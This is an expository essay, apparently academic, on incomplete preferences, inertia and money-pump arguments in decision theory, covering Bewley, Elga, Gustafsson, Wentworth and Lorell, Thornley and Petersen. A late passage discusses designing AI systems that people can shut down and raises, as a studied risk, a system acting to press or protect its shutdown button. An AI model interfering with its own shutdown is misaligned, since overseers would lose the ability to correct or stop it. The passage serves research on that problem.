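Barberà and Gerber (2017), in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*, work out which results an agenda setter can achieve when voters look ahead in this way. Under unanimity, these are exactly the options that are not *Pareto dominated*, meaning that no other option is better for every voter. Their main analysis favours the later of two options, but they report that this result also holds when the earlier one stays unless everyone prefers to move. In their model the agenda setter can put any option first, whereas the agent's starting holding is fixed. This difference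 does not change the possible results in the example, which are still A+ and B.

If the agenda starts with S and we work backwards from the last vote, strategic voters end with B only in the two orders that put B last, whereas the inertia agent ends with B only in the two orders that put B first. To lead a committee of strategic voters to B, a trader would therefore have to offer B last instead of first.

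Barberà and Gerber also find that, under amendment voting, unanimity gives the agenda setter at least as many possible results as any other voting threshold, whatever the voters' preferences. The order matters unless some option beats all the others and nothing beats it. Simple majority rule meets this condition for the widest range of preferences. With an odd number of voters, majority rule ranks every pair of options, so the agenda setter has influence only when majority preferences form a cycle, with x beating y, y beating z and z beating x. Unanimity rules out such cycles but leaves many pairs unranked, which gives the agenda setter even more influence.

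### Whether the outcome is arbitrary

If the order of the offers decides what the agent gets, the result looks arbitrary. Two people with the same beliefs, tastes, starting point and offers can end up with different things because one of them heard about B first, which has no bearing on whether B is better than A+.

Bewley grants that indeterminate decisions may look like a defect in his theory, since theories should explain as much as possible, but he suspects they are a real and important part of economic life. He does not think all behaviour has to express a preference, so a person might even show a strong liking for B over A+ without contradicting the theory. Such choices can be erratic without being irrational, because the person is not making them in pursuit of a goal.

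This is a good answer to the charge of irrationality. In either order, the agent ends with an undominated option that it prefers to S, and it has no view about whether the other option would have been better. Settling on a single prior would not obviously help, because the result would then depend on an equally arbitrary choice of prior instead of on the order of the offers. An agent that picked 0.43 would always end with B, and one that picked 0.44 with A+, although its evidence might give no reason to favour either figure.

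The answer is weaker for D. The agent does not rank D against A+ or B, but it prefers a coin toss between A+ and B to D. It misses this preferred option because it considers the offers one at a time.

Bewley's answer also does not address the trader's influence. It defends an agent that has no grounds for choosing between two options, but the trader may have grounds and can use them to choose for the agent. If p really is 0.6, an agent that tossed a coin between A+ and B would get 12.5 on average, but the trader can make sure that it gets only 11.2. The agent could prevent the trader from choosing for it by asking to see the whole menu before accepting anything. It could then plan to end up with either A+ or B, whatever the order of the offers, though the theory would still not tell it which to choose.

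## Stand-alone bets, packages and risk aversion

The order of swap offers matters because each swap makes the agent give up what it acquired before. A *stand-alone bet* adds to the current holding and replaces nothing. Suppose the agent holds H and someone offers it a bet g, with payoffs in utility. Accepting changes the holding from H to H + g, so the agent accepts if and only if

min E_π((H + g) − H) = min E_π(g) > 0.

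H cancels out, so whether the agent accepts a bet depends only on the bet and the priors. If the priors stay the same, the agent accepts the same bets in every order and ends with H plus the sum of those bets.

In the five-option example, moving from S = (10, 10) to A, B or A+ changes the payoffs by (6, −2), (−2, 6) or (7, −1), respectively. As stand-alone bets, these changes have lowest expected values of 1.2, 1.2 and 2.2 when p is again between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent accepts all three in any order and ends with (21, 13). When a trader offered the same changes as swaps, the agent ended with A+ or B, depending on the order.

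### The cone of acceptable gambles

The gambles that the agent prefers to nothing form a convex cone, which Bewley calls K and from which he derives the set of priors. In the example, a gamble (x₁, x₂) is in K if 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ and 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ are both positive.

According to Bewley, the statistical work of Smith, Williams and Walley tends to focus on K, the set of "desirable" or "acceptable" gambles, rather than on the preference ordering. Sums of gambles in K are also in K, and no gamble in K pays zero or less in every state. Stand-alone bets that the agent accepts therefore can't add up to a certain loss.

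The set of acceptable stand-alone bets is always K, but the acceptable options in a swap are H + k, where k is in K, so the cone moves with the holding H. This may be why the statisticians could leave inertia implicit. If every offer is a stand-alone gamble, refusing always means a change of zero, so they did not need to say how the status quo moves.

Bewley remarks that statisticians do not seem to use incomplete preferences, and that Williams does not mention them. He sees no reason for statisticians to accept the ambiguities these preferences bring, and thinks Gilboa–Schmeidler preferences suit their purposes better.

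### Two refusals that cost a certain gain

The sum of two unacceptable gambles can also be acceptable, as with the earlier pair of tickets at 0.45 each. The bets (12, −10) and (−10, 12) are another example. The first has expected value 22p − 10, which is −1.2 at p = 0.4, and the second has expected value 12 − 22p, which is −1.2 at p = 0.6. The agent therefore refuses both bets when they are offered one at a time, in either order, but would accept them as a package because together they pay 2 in both states.

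The lowest expected value of a package is at least the sum of the lowest expected values of its parts. It can be higher because different parts may have different least favourable priors. Here the agent would have to be paid more than 1.2 to take either bet alone, and so more than 2.4 to take both separately, but it would pay anything under 2 for the package.

An agent with one prior can't miss a sure gain this way, because if neither bet has a positive expected value under that prior, their sum doesn't either. But an agent with even a narrow interval of priors can miss one if the stakes are large. Suppose a trader splits a certain gain of 2 into the bets (1 + k, 1 − k) and (1 − k, 1 + k). If the interval is centred on 0.5 and has width w, each bet has a lowest expected value of 1 − kw, so the agent refuses both when k is at least 1/w. This threshold is 5 for the interval from 0.4 to 0.6,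 and 100 for an interval of width 0.01.

Packaging can also determine which of two incomparable holdings the agent ends up with. If the agent is offered (6, −2) and (−10, 12) separately, it takes only (6, −2). It accepts the two as a package if that is the only offer, since the package pays (−4, 10) and has a lowest expected value of 1.6. The agent prefers neither result to the other. A trader who can't influence the agent by reordering stand-alone bets may still do so by bundling them.

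### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) uses a similar pair of bets to argue that a perfectly rational agent has exactly one prior. His opponents think unspecific evidence calls for unspecific beliefs. Elga illustrates their view with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems wrong to have an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and more natural to have a range, such as 10 to 80 per cent. More computing power would not help, because the evidence seems too thin.

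An agent with that range of probabilities for some proposition H then receives two offers in quick succession.

| Bet | If H is true | If H is false | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −$10 | +$15 | −$5 | +$12.50 |
| Second | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

The agent knows in advance that both offers are coming and that its opinion about H will not change between them. Its utility is linear in dollars, an assumption Elga makes only for convenience. His main premise is that a perfectly rational agent accepts at least one bet here. It need not accept both, since an agent that is confident enough of H would rather have the second bet alone. An agent with one prior always accepts at least one, because it refuses the first only if its probability for H is at least 0.6 and the second only if that probability is at most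 0.4.

If the agent applies the inertia rule to each bet separately, it must refuse both. Many other rules for sets of priors permit this. Isaac Levi, who proposed one of them, accepted the consequence. Elga also quotes Teddy Seidenfeld's remark about a general who supposedly defined a coward as someone who would refuse both sides of a bet at odds of 1:2. Seidenfeld said he did not know whether such a person was a coward, but was sure that cowards could be rational.

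Elga admits that he has no further argument for his premise and asks readers to picture someone turning down both bets. He then looks for a rule that would forbid this while still allowing unspecific beliefs. Under the *midpoint rule*, the agent bets as if the probability of H were 0.45. It would accept both bets, but it would also assign a value of exactly $45 to a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. Elga argues that evidence too thin to support an exact probability cannot support an exact price either. Three other proposals let the agent's first choice affect its second.

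- *Narrowing*: when the agent refuses the first bet, it drops the priors under which refusing was a mistake. Its range for H shrinks to between 0.6 and 0.8, and it accepts the second bet.
- *Planning*: when the agent refuses the first bet, it forms a plan to accept the second, and keeps to that plan.
- *Sequences*: either refusal is rational on its own, but refusing the first bet and then the second is an irrational sequence.

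Elga objects to narrowing because it changes the agent's beliefs without new evidence. Under narrowing, someone unsure about rain who puts on a poncho would have to become confident of rain, although the choice of clothes reveals nothing about the weather. He argues against planning and sequences with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she has refused the first bet and is considering the second. In another, she has been offered only the second. Her beliefs and the second bet's possible gains and losses are the same in both situations, so Elga thinks rationality can't require her to accept it in one and allow her to refuse it in the other.

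The inertia agent treats Sally's two situations alike because its response to a stand-alone bet never depends on earlier offers. For the same reason, the order of the bets doesn't matter and the agent misses the $5. If it would refuse each bet on its own, it must also refuse both when they are offered one after the other.

### Whether refusing both is a mistake

In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler denies that Elga's premise follows from the principle against choosing a dominated option. Taking both bets is certainly better than taking neither, but the agent never chooses between those two options because it decides about one bet first and then the other. Being able to bind oneself to a series of choices would be convenient, but Chandler doesn't think rationality requires it.

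This is a fair defence of an agent that can't commit itself. Bewley's agent, however, chooses a plan for the offers it foresees, and the plan to refuse both is dominated. If it plans to accept both, inertia can help it carry out the plan. Once it has taken the first bet, accepting the second is its status quo, and it goes ahead because refusing is not better under every prior. Elga would object that Sally has no reason to care about her plan. Bewley only needs to say that she may rationally keep it, not that she must.

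A second reply concerns Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule. Elga originally said that an agent following this rule could often refuse both bets. Seidenfeld pressed him on closely related points in correspondence, and Sahlin and Weirich defended the rule against his argument in *Unsharp sharpness*. Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (2016) sets out the calculation and lists Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele among others who made the same point. The lowest expected values of the agent's total winnings are as follows:

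| | Accept the second bet | Refuse the second bet |
|---|---|---|
| After accepting the first | +5 | −5 |
| After refusing the first | −7.5 | 0 |

The agent knows that it will accept the second bet if and only if it accepts the first, so it compares a certain gain of 5 with a gain of 0 and accepts both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his criticism does not apply to the rule, but adds that the rule has other drawbacks, such as sometimes requiring an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

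An inertia agent that judges each bet separately gains nothing by looking ahead in this way. It predicts that it will refuse the second bet whatever it does now, because the change of (+15, −10) fails its test whatever it already holds. Accepting the first bet would therefore leave it with a possible loss of $10, so it refuses that bet too. The Gilboa–Schmeidler agent does better because it evaluates its total position, so the second bet becomes attractive as a hedge once it holds the first.

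Chandler proves that the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's premise, which applies only to agents that know their own beliefs and are certain that they will later choose rationally, remember their first choice and hold the same opinion of H. Rules that permit any undominated choice still fail this version. In Chandler's counterexample, the agent has one prior under which H is certainly true and another under which H is certainly false. It thinks it has an even chance of accepting the second bet, whether or not it accepts the first. Under the prior that makes H certain, refusing the first bet is worth 7.5 on average and accepting it is worth −2.5, so the agent may refuse the first bet and then, because of the other prior, refuse the second.

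Mahtani argues that people with imprecise probabilities can't usually predict their own choices as the second reply requires. She compares them to someone who has glimpsed a jar of sweets and must say whether it holds at least 150. The person might answer on a whim, and could easily have answered differently with the same evidence. Mahtani thinks this instability is a mark of imprecise probabilities, because without it there would be little reason to deny that the person has precise ones.

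The inertia agent is an exception. It consistently refuses both to buy and to sell a ticket on H at any price between 0.1 and 0.8 of the prize. An agent with one prior that trades whenever it expects a gain would not refuse both across a range of prices. Mahtani's objection may still apply to people who don't follow a fixed rule.

### If the second bet is a surprise

Elga's premise applies only to agents that know about both bets in advance. An agent that could not have expected the second bet has made no mistake by his standard, but it still misses out on the $5. The rules lead to different results depending on whether the agent could have expected the second bet.

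| Rule | Both bets foreseen | Second bet unforeseen |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia rule, one bet at a time | Neither | Neither |
| Undominated plan, with inertia after a surprise | At least one | The first or neither |
| Gilboa–Schmeidler rule | Both | Neither |
| Midpoint rule | Both | Both |
| Narrowing | At least one | At least one |

An agent that plans only for the first bet may accept or refuse it, because neither choice is better under every prior. When the second bet then arrives unexpectedly, the agent refuses it because of inertia.

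The Gilboa–Schmeidler agent needs to know about the second bet when it considers the first. The first bet alone has a lowest expected value of −5, so an agent unaware of the second bet refuses the first, and then refuses the second for a similar reason. The planning proposal, as Elga states it, binds the agent only if nothing unforeseen happens. The sequence proposal could help an agent that remembers its first refusal. But Mahtani points out that its defenders might count choices as a sequence only if the agent sees them as parts of a larger action or suspects that it will carry them all out, which would exclude cases where the second bet comes as a surprise.

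The midpoint rule works without foresight, but only by making the agent bet at exact odds. Elga's errata credit Sarah Moss with an example in which an agent following this rule bets unlike any rational agent with precise probabilities, which he considers a further objection to the rule. Narrowing also works without foresight, but an agent that refuses the first bet and then accepts the second ends with the second bet alone. Under the agent's original priors, the expected value of that bet ranges from −$7.50 to +$10, and the agent has still missed the certain $5.

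Narrowing the range also makes the order matter again. If the offers come in the opposite order and the agent refuses the bet that pays if H is true, its range shrinks to between 0.1 and 0.4. It then accepts the bet that pays if H is false, so in either order the agent ends up with the bet offered last.

A simpler remedy works only if the trader leaves the first offer open. When the second bet arrives, the agent can consider the two as a package, which passes the inertia rule without any change in the agent's beliefs.

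### Diminishing utility brings order back

So far the payoffs have been in utility, or in money for an agent whose utility is linear in money. Most people value an extra dollar less as they get richer, which makes them averse to risk even when they know the odds. Bewley distinguishes this risk aversion from the aversion to uncertainty that comes from having several priors. Either can make an agent refuse a bet, but risk aversion can make the order of stand-alone bets matter even for an agent with a single prior.

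Suppose an agent has a wealth of 10 in both states, and its utility is the natural logarithm of its wealth. Its priors again range from p = 0.4 to p = 0.6. A trader offers two stand-alone bets in money, (+6, −2) and (+5, −2).

| Order | Wealth before the offer | Bet | Change in expected utility at p = 0.4 | At p = 0.6 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 first | (10, 10) | (+6, −2) | +0.054 | +0.193 | Accept |
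| | (16, 8) | (+5, −2) | −0.064 | +0.048 | Refuse |
| +5 first | (10, 10) | (+5, −2) | +0.028 | +0.154 | Accept |
| | (15, 8) | (+6, −2) | −0.038 | +0.087 | Refuse |

The agent accepts whichever bet comes first and refuses the other. Once its wealth in state 2 is 8, losing another 2 lowers its utility by 0.288, compared with 0.223 when its wealth was 10. Winning 5 also adds less utility, 0.272 from a wealth of 16 compared with 0.405 from 10. Even when a bet's payoffs in money are fixed, its payoffs in utility depend on the agent's current wealth, so the agent's current holding no longer cancels out of the test.

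An agent with the single prior p = 0.4 responds the same way. Its preferences are complete, so incompleteness can't be the cause of the order dependence. The order matters because each bet changes the value of the other and the agent judges them one at a time. If it knew that both were coming, it would take only (+6, −2), whatever the order, because that gives it the highest expected utility of the four possible results.

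With foresight, the agent with the whole range of priors would avoid ending with (15, 8), which is never better than (16, 8) and is worse in state 1. But it still could not rank (16, 8) against (21, 6), the result of taking both bets, because (16, 8) has the higher expected utility at p = 0.4 and (21, 6) has the higher at p = 0.6.

An agent that does not foresee the second offer can end up with (15, 8) even though (16, 8) was available from the same two bets. This can't happen in a single round of swap offers under a fixed set of priors, because the final holding is then always undominated. Here, after taking (+5, −2), the agent would exchange it for (+6, −2), but the trader offers only to add the second bet to the first.

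The effect depends on the size of the stakes relative to the agent's wealth. With wealth of 1,000 in each state, the agent accepts both bets in either order, because losing a few units hardly changes the value of an additional unit.

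## Offers that depend on what the agent already holds

In the earlier examples, the trader made the same offers whatever the agent did. Often an offer is open only to someone who has accepted an earlier one. Suppose the agent holds A = (16, 8), its priors for p again range from 0.4 to 0.6, and a trader offers it B = (8, 16) in exchange for A. If the agent accepts, the trader will offer A+ = (17, 9) in exchange for B. If the agent refuses, the trader will make no more offers.

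A and B are incomparable, so the agent refuses the trade and keeps A. Two trades would have taken it to A+, which yields one more unit than A in each state, so the agent misses a guaranteed improvement by following the inertia rule.

This is consistent with the earlier result that the final holding is undominated among everything on the menu. The proof of that result requires the trader to offer every option at some point, whatever the agent holds. If the trader offered B and then A+ unconditionally, the agent would refuse B and swap A for A+. Here, an agent that refuses B is never offered A+.

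The missed improvement can be any size. If the second offer were (116, 108), an agent that considered each offer only as it arrived would still refuse B.

### Why foresight alone does not help

An agent that knows the whole arrangement in advance can use *backward induction*, which means predicting its last choice first and then treating each earlier choice as a choice between the results it would lead to. At the last choice, the agent would hold B and could swap it for A+. If B has become the status quo, the agent refuses, because A+ and B are incomparable too. Accepting B therefore leads to B, and the agent prefers to stay with A.

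The agent predicts its own behaviour correctly, but this gives it no reason to accept B. If it kept comparing offers with A, it would accept A+ at the second step and, foreseeing this, take B at the first. But a fixed point of comparison can also lead the agent to trade A+ for A-, as shown earlier.

Foresight limits the loss. Suppose the second offer is A plus s units in each state. Starting from B, its lowest expected gain is s − 1.6, so the agent would accept it if s were above 1.6 and, foreseeing this, would take B first. An agent with foresight can therefore miss a guaranteed gain of at most 1.6. This limit depends on the intermediate option, and would be 3.2 if the agent had to pass through (0, 24) instead of B.

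If a trader offered the two swaps as one package, the agent would accept, because the package exchanges A for A+. An agent that chose a whole plan in advance, as Bewley's does when it foresees the offers, would also rule out keeping A, because making both swaps is a better plan. But when that agent reaches B, it no longer prefers to go on to A+, so it needs some rule that gives weight to its plan or to the options it has passed up.

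### Two meanings of "worse off"

Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, found that keeping the status quo avoids dominated outcomes in simple settings but not in more complex ones. It works for a fixed list of swap offers, but can fail if even one offer depends on the response to another.

Whether this is irrational depends on what we compare the agent's outcome with. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, holds that keeping the status quo protects agents from harm whether their judgements about their welfare are incomplete or their choices are intransitive. That is true if harm means ending up worse off than before, since the agent that keeps A has lost nothing, but the agent is still worse off than it could have been.

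In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences can never compel it to accept a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it also never accepts a sure loss voluntarily or passes up a sure gain. The inertia agent is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson blames the agent's incomplete preferences. He argues that they can force an otherwise rational agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, even when it knows every offer in advance. His *Precaution Money Pump* consists of up to four offers to an agent that holds A. Accepting any of them ends the trading, and an agent that refuses them all keeps A. With the figures used here, the offers could be:

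| Offer | Option | Relation to earlier options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (15.5, 7.5) | A less 0.5 in each state |
| 2 | (15, 7) | A-, or A less 1 |
| 3 | (8, 16) | B |
| 4 | (7.5, 15.5) | B less 0.5 |

Gustafsson supplements backward induction with a precaution. It is irrational to choose X over Y if X could lead, through later choices that are not irrational, to something worse than Y could lead to, and Y could not lead to anything worse than X could. The argument then runs backwards:

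1. At the fourth offer, the agent has no preference between A and B less 0.5, so it may rationally choose either.
2. At the third offer, refusing could lead to B less 0.5, which is worse than B, and could not lead to anything better than B. The agent must therefore accept B.
3. At the second offer, the choice is in effect between A- and B. The agent may again choose either.
4. At the first offer, refusing could lead to A-, which is worse than A less 0.5, and could not lead to anything better. The agent must accept.

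It ends with (15.5, 7.5), although it could have kept (16, 8) by refusing everything.

Gustafsson's argument assumes fairly little about the agent's future rationality. He thinks it implausible that people who have just chosen irrationally must still trust themselves to choose rationally, so he assumes only that the agent stays rational, and expects to, at points it can reach without an irrational choice. The argument relies mostly on other assumptions. Under *Decision-Tree Separability*, the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Under the *Principle of Future-Choice Independence*, whether a choice is rational now cannot depend on what the agent will actually choose later. He also assumes that an irrational sequence of choices must contain at least one irrational choice, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences are themselves irrational. Finally,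 he assumes that rational preferences cannot force an agent into irrationality in any possible situation, however unlikely.

An agent following the inertia rule refuses all four offers and keeps A. It knows that it would refuse the fourth, so it has no reason to accept any earlier offer. Gustafsson considers a similar reply, in which an agent is certain that it will follow some tie-breaking rule. He answers that his argument concerns what the agent may rationally do later, not what it expects to do. The reply would work only if departing from the rule were irrational, and that would violate Decision-Tree Separability.

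Bewley claims only that inertia is consistent with rationality, so he cannot object that departing from it is irrational. But the precaution looks excessive, because an agent that reliably keeps A would give up 0.5 to avoid a mistake it was not going to make.

For the conditional offer of A+, the same precaution requires a different choice from inertia. Keeping A leaves the agent with something worse than A+, while accepting B leaves it with B or A+, neither of which is worse than A. The agent must therefore accept B. It need not then trade B for A+, and if it follows the inertia rule from that point, it stays at B.

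Completeness may also seem too demanding. Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, notes that economic models require agents to compare detailed plans for a lifetime of consumption, and calls these comparisons "herculean". Gustafsson replies that an agent need not store a ranking of every pair of options, only have a way to produce one when asked, just as a calculator works out sums without storing them all. This removes the need for storage, but an agent whose evidence does not favour one probability over another also lacks the inputs for the calculation.

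### A committee that trades by unanimous consent

Researchers on AI safety often argue that a capable system will behave as if it maximised a utility function, because otherwise it would waste resources or let others exploit it. John Wentworth challenged this in his essay *Why Subagents?* with the counterexample of an agent that refuses to swap anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. He argued that a market of utility-maximising traders can be just as hard to exploit even though the market as a whole doesn't maximise any utility function, because what it ends up with depends on the path it takes. He suggested that any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences could be viewed as a committee of utility maximisers, each with a veto.

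Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that such a committee would do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of its vetoes. In the paper's example, John and David share a pizza and change the topping only if both prefer the new one.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | Corresponding option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | A |
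| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | A+ |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | B |

John and David, who make up the committee, both prefer pepperoni to mushroom but disagree about how either compares with anchovy. John therefore vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni. Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up that veto. The committee would then rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so its preferences over these toppings would be complete.

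The contract may be unfair if one kind of offer is more common than the other. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to give up each veto only with a certain probability. They choose the probabilities so that the agent becomes more likely to end with pepperoni and less likely to end with mushroom, while the chance of anchovy stays the same.

To test the method, suppose an agent with a set of priors has a one in four chance of starting with A and getting a single offer of B. Otherwise it starts with B and gets a single offer of A+. These chances do not depend on the state. Under the inertia rule, the agent refuses whichever offer it gets.

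| Policy chosen in advance | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A+ | Gain at p = 0.4 | Gain at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept both offers | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | −0.05 | +1.55 |
| Accept B, and accept A+ one time in three | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Accepting every offer is not a unanimous improvement, because under the prior p = 0.4 it gives up B too often. The randomised policy is an improvement under every prior, because it leaves the chance of B unchanged and replaces a one in four chance of A with the same chance of A+.

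Wentworth and Lorell claim that such a gain is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and cannot rank a third against either. They call this *strong incompleteness*. The sweetening test detects this pattern, so agents with several priors will usually show it. If no three options fit the pattern, a utility function can represent the preferences. They conclude that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must be a utility maximiser.

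They call the argument informal and point out several gaps. The committee members look ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade. This makes sense if a designer, or evolution, sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent, but it is odd in an agent that sets its own. The members must also agree about which offers are likely, and an agent's priors may differ on this. Suppose the priors cover every combination of a chance of starting with A from 0.1 to 0.5 and a value of p from 0.4 to 0.6. At a chance of 0.1 and p = 0.4, the probability of accepting A+ must be less than about 0.30 times the probability of accepting B. At a chance of 0.5 and p = 0.6, it must be more than about 0.62 times that probability, so no policy meets both conditions.

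### Remembering what one has passed up

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or else pursue dominated strategies. He also rejects the conclusion that avoiding dominated strategies requires complete preferences. He suggests that agents with incomplete preferences adopt a policy of never settling for an option worse than one they turned down earlier.

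This policy stops an agent from trading A for B and then B for A-, but it does not guarantee a gain. In the conditional example, an agent that keeps A has turned down only B. Since A is not worse than B, the policy allows the agent to stop with A.

In reply to Wentworth and Lorell, Thornley proposed a more demanding *Caprice Rule*, named after a similar rule of Brian Weatherson's. An agent must not follow a sequence of trades if another available sequence gives a result that is at least as good by all of its utility functions and better by at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the sequences that remain. For an agent with a set of priors, each prior supplies one way of ranking the results. The rule then works as follows:

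1. List the possible sequences. The agent can keep A, take B and stop, or take B and then A+.
2. Remove the sequence that keeps A, because A+ is better under every prior.
3. Choose either of the other two. Both begin by accepting B.

The agent ends with B or A+. The rule allows it to stop at B, so A+ isn't guaranteed, but the agent no longer ends with something worse than it could have had. The rule ensures this without a prior contract, so the agent would gain nothing by signing one.

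Wentworth objected that agents rarely know which trades will be available. In his example, John and David must decide whether to accept anchovy before they know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain opportunity as a lottery. Suppose the trader will offer A+ after B with probability α. The plan to take B, and then A+ if the trader offers it, is worth 12.8 − 0.6α at p = 0.4 and 11.2 + 2.6α at p = 0.6, while keeping A is worth 11.2 and 12.8 respectively. The plan beats keeping A under every prior only if α is above 8/13, or about 0.62. Below that, the agent may do either. The same calculation applies if the trader has promised A+ but might break the promise.

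If α is 0.5 and p is 0.6, the plan is worth 0.3 less than A, even though it leads either to A+, which is better than A, or to B, which is not worse. So these comparisons between outcomes do not show that the agent should take B when α is small. Thornley adds that the principle needed for that inference would make preferences cyclic. Let B- = (7, 15) and B+ = (9, 17). By that principle, B would be better than an even chance of B- or A+, which would be better than A. A would be better than an even chance of A- or B+, which would be better than B. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) discusses a related principle about when one gamble must be preferred to another.

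Thornley also questioned whether commitment always helps a short-sighted agent. Suppose an agent must choose between A and B, and two situations are equally likely. In the first, choosing B would give it access to A+, and in the second, choosing A would give it access to B+. If it chooses A with probability x, its chance of missing an improvement on what it chose is x/2 + (1 − x)/2, which is one half whatever x is. A designer therefore can't reduce that chance by making the agent always choose A or always choose B, unless the designer knows that one situation is more likely than the other.

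### Petersen's formal rule

Petersen turns these ideas into a rule called *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. At each choice, the agent does two things:

1. It considers the plans it can still carry out and removes any that lead to something worse than another one does. If it is indifferent between a removed plan and a remaining one, it removes that one too.
2. From the plans that are left, it chooses any that was not already worse than an available plan at an earlier point.

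In the conditional example, keeping A fails the first step because the plan to reach A+ is better. The agent takes B, and may then keep it or exchange it for A+. If B leads to A- instead, an agent holding B has no preference between B and A-, so both pass the first step. But A- is worse than A, which the agent could have kept earlier, so the agent refuses A- at the second step.

The rule also avoids dominated results when the agent faces Gustafsson's four offers. Of the five possible results, only A and B are undominated. The agent refuses the two reduced versions of A, accepts or refuses B, and refuses the reduced version of B if it reaches that offer. The rule works by letting past options affect present choices, which Decision-Tree Separability forbids, so Gustafsson's objection about sunk costs applies to it.

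The next table compares the rules when the agent starts with A and the trader first offers B. In the last column, the agent knows in advance that the trader will offer A- next.

| Rule | What the agent must remember | B leads to A+, foreseen | B leads to A+, unforeseen | B leads to A-, foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia rule | Nothing | A | A | A |
| Gustafsson's precaution | Nothing | B or A+ | A, B or A+ | A |
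| Never settle for less than you turned down | Options passed up | A, B or A+ | A, B or A+ | A or B |
| Caprice Rule | Its plan or options passed up | B or A+ | A, B or A+ | A or B |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | Options passed up | B or A+ | A, B or A+ | A or B |
| Single prior p = 0.5 | Nothing | A+ | A | A |

Petersen proves that his rule always leads to an undominated result when the agent knows which offers will follow from its choices. This holds whether the agent follows the best plan it can see or uses backward induction to predict its later choices. The agent's preferences need not be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. He extends the result to cases in which chance events affect what the agent can do, but there he assumes that the agent has precise probabilities and is undecided only about values, so those proofs do not automatically cover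 an agent with a set of priors.

### Whether such an agent has complete preferences in practice

A rule that remembers past options can make an agent's preferences look more complete than they are. Suppose an agent swaps A for B and is then unexpectedly offered A-. It refuses, however often the offer is repeated, because it gave up A, which it prefers to A-. An observer who saw only these refusals might think the agent preferred B to A-. Petersen uses the term *trammelling* for the concern that an agent's behaviour will gradually become that of an agent with complete preferences.

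The concern matters to Thornley because he wants to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that people can shut down. A system with no preference between earlier and later shutdown would have less reason to interfere with the shutdown button, but this advantage could disappear if its preferences became complete.

Petersen argues that an agent that foresees its options keeps its incomplete preferences. He compares it to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone to either one. He also shows that when unexpected offers arrive, the agent can still choose arbitrarily between any options it cannot rank, provided none is worse than something else it has encountered. If no new options appear, its behaviour does not become any more complete.

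He also proves a limit on how far the process can go when new options do appear, but he assumes that comparability is transitive, meaning that if X can be ranked against Y, and Y against Z, then X can be ranked against Z. This fails in the five-option example, where the agent can rank S against both A and B but cannot rank A against B. A set of priors generally produces such cases, so this limit gives little assurance about Bewley's agent.

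Wentworth was not persuaded by the argument about foreseen options. He thinks that if an agent chooses a plan at the start and then carries it out as though its preferences were complete, the rule has only moved the problem to the beginning. The concern with a shutdown button is whether the system ever acts to press or protect it, and a system could choose a plan to do either. Petersen agreed that being free to choose among several plans does not by itself make a system safe to shut down, and said that Thornley's proposal contains further requirements for that. The same agent might still choose differently if it faced the same choice again, which an agent with complete and strict preferences would not.

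Committing to a complete ranking does not solve the original problem either if the agent does not foresee the offer of A+. Under the "coherently arbitrary" policies that *Choices without preferences* allows, such an agent would refuse B and never be offered A+ if it had chosen a value of 0.5 or more for p. If it had chosen 0.4375 or less, it would take B and keep it. It would take B and then trade it for A+ only if it happened to choose a value between these two.

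## News that arrives between offers

The proof against money pumps assumes that the agent's priors stay the same from one offer to the next. If the agent learns something relevant between two offers, its priors should change, and it may then accept a trade it would have refused earlier.

An agent with one prior updates it by *conditioning*. When it learns that an event E has occurred, it rules out the states in which E is false and rescales the probabilities of the remaining states so that they add up to one. An agent that updates *prior by prior* does this separately for every prior in its set, and then applies the inertia rule to the results. It accepts X when holding H if and only if

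E_π(X − H | E) > 0 for every π in Π,

where the bar means "given E".

Bewley derives this way of updating from the assumption that, after learning E, the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it would have preferred X to Y beforehand if both paid zero outside E. If both pay zero outside E, their expected difference under a prior π is π(E) × E_π(X − Y | E). Every prior in Bewley's set gives every possible event a positive probability, so this product has the same sign as the expected difference given E.

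### Trading down after a report

Suppose the agent holds A = (16, 8) and its priors put p, the probability of state 1, between 0.1 and 0.2. A trader offers B = (8, 16). The expected gain is 8 − 16p, which is at least 4.8, so the agent accepts.

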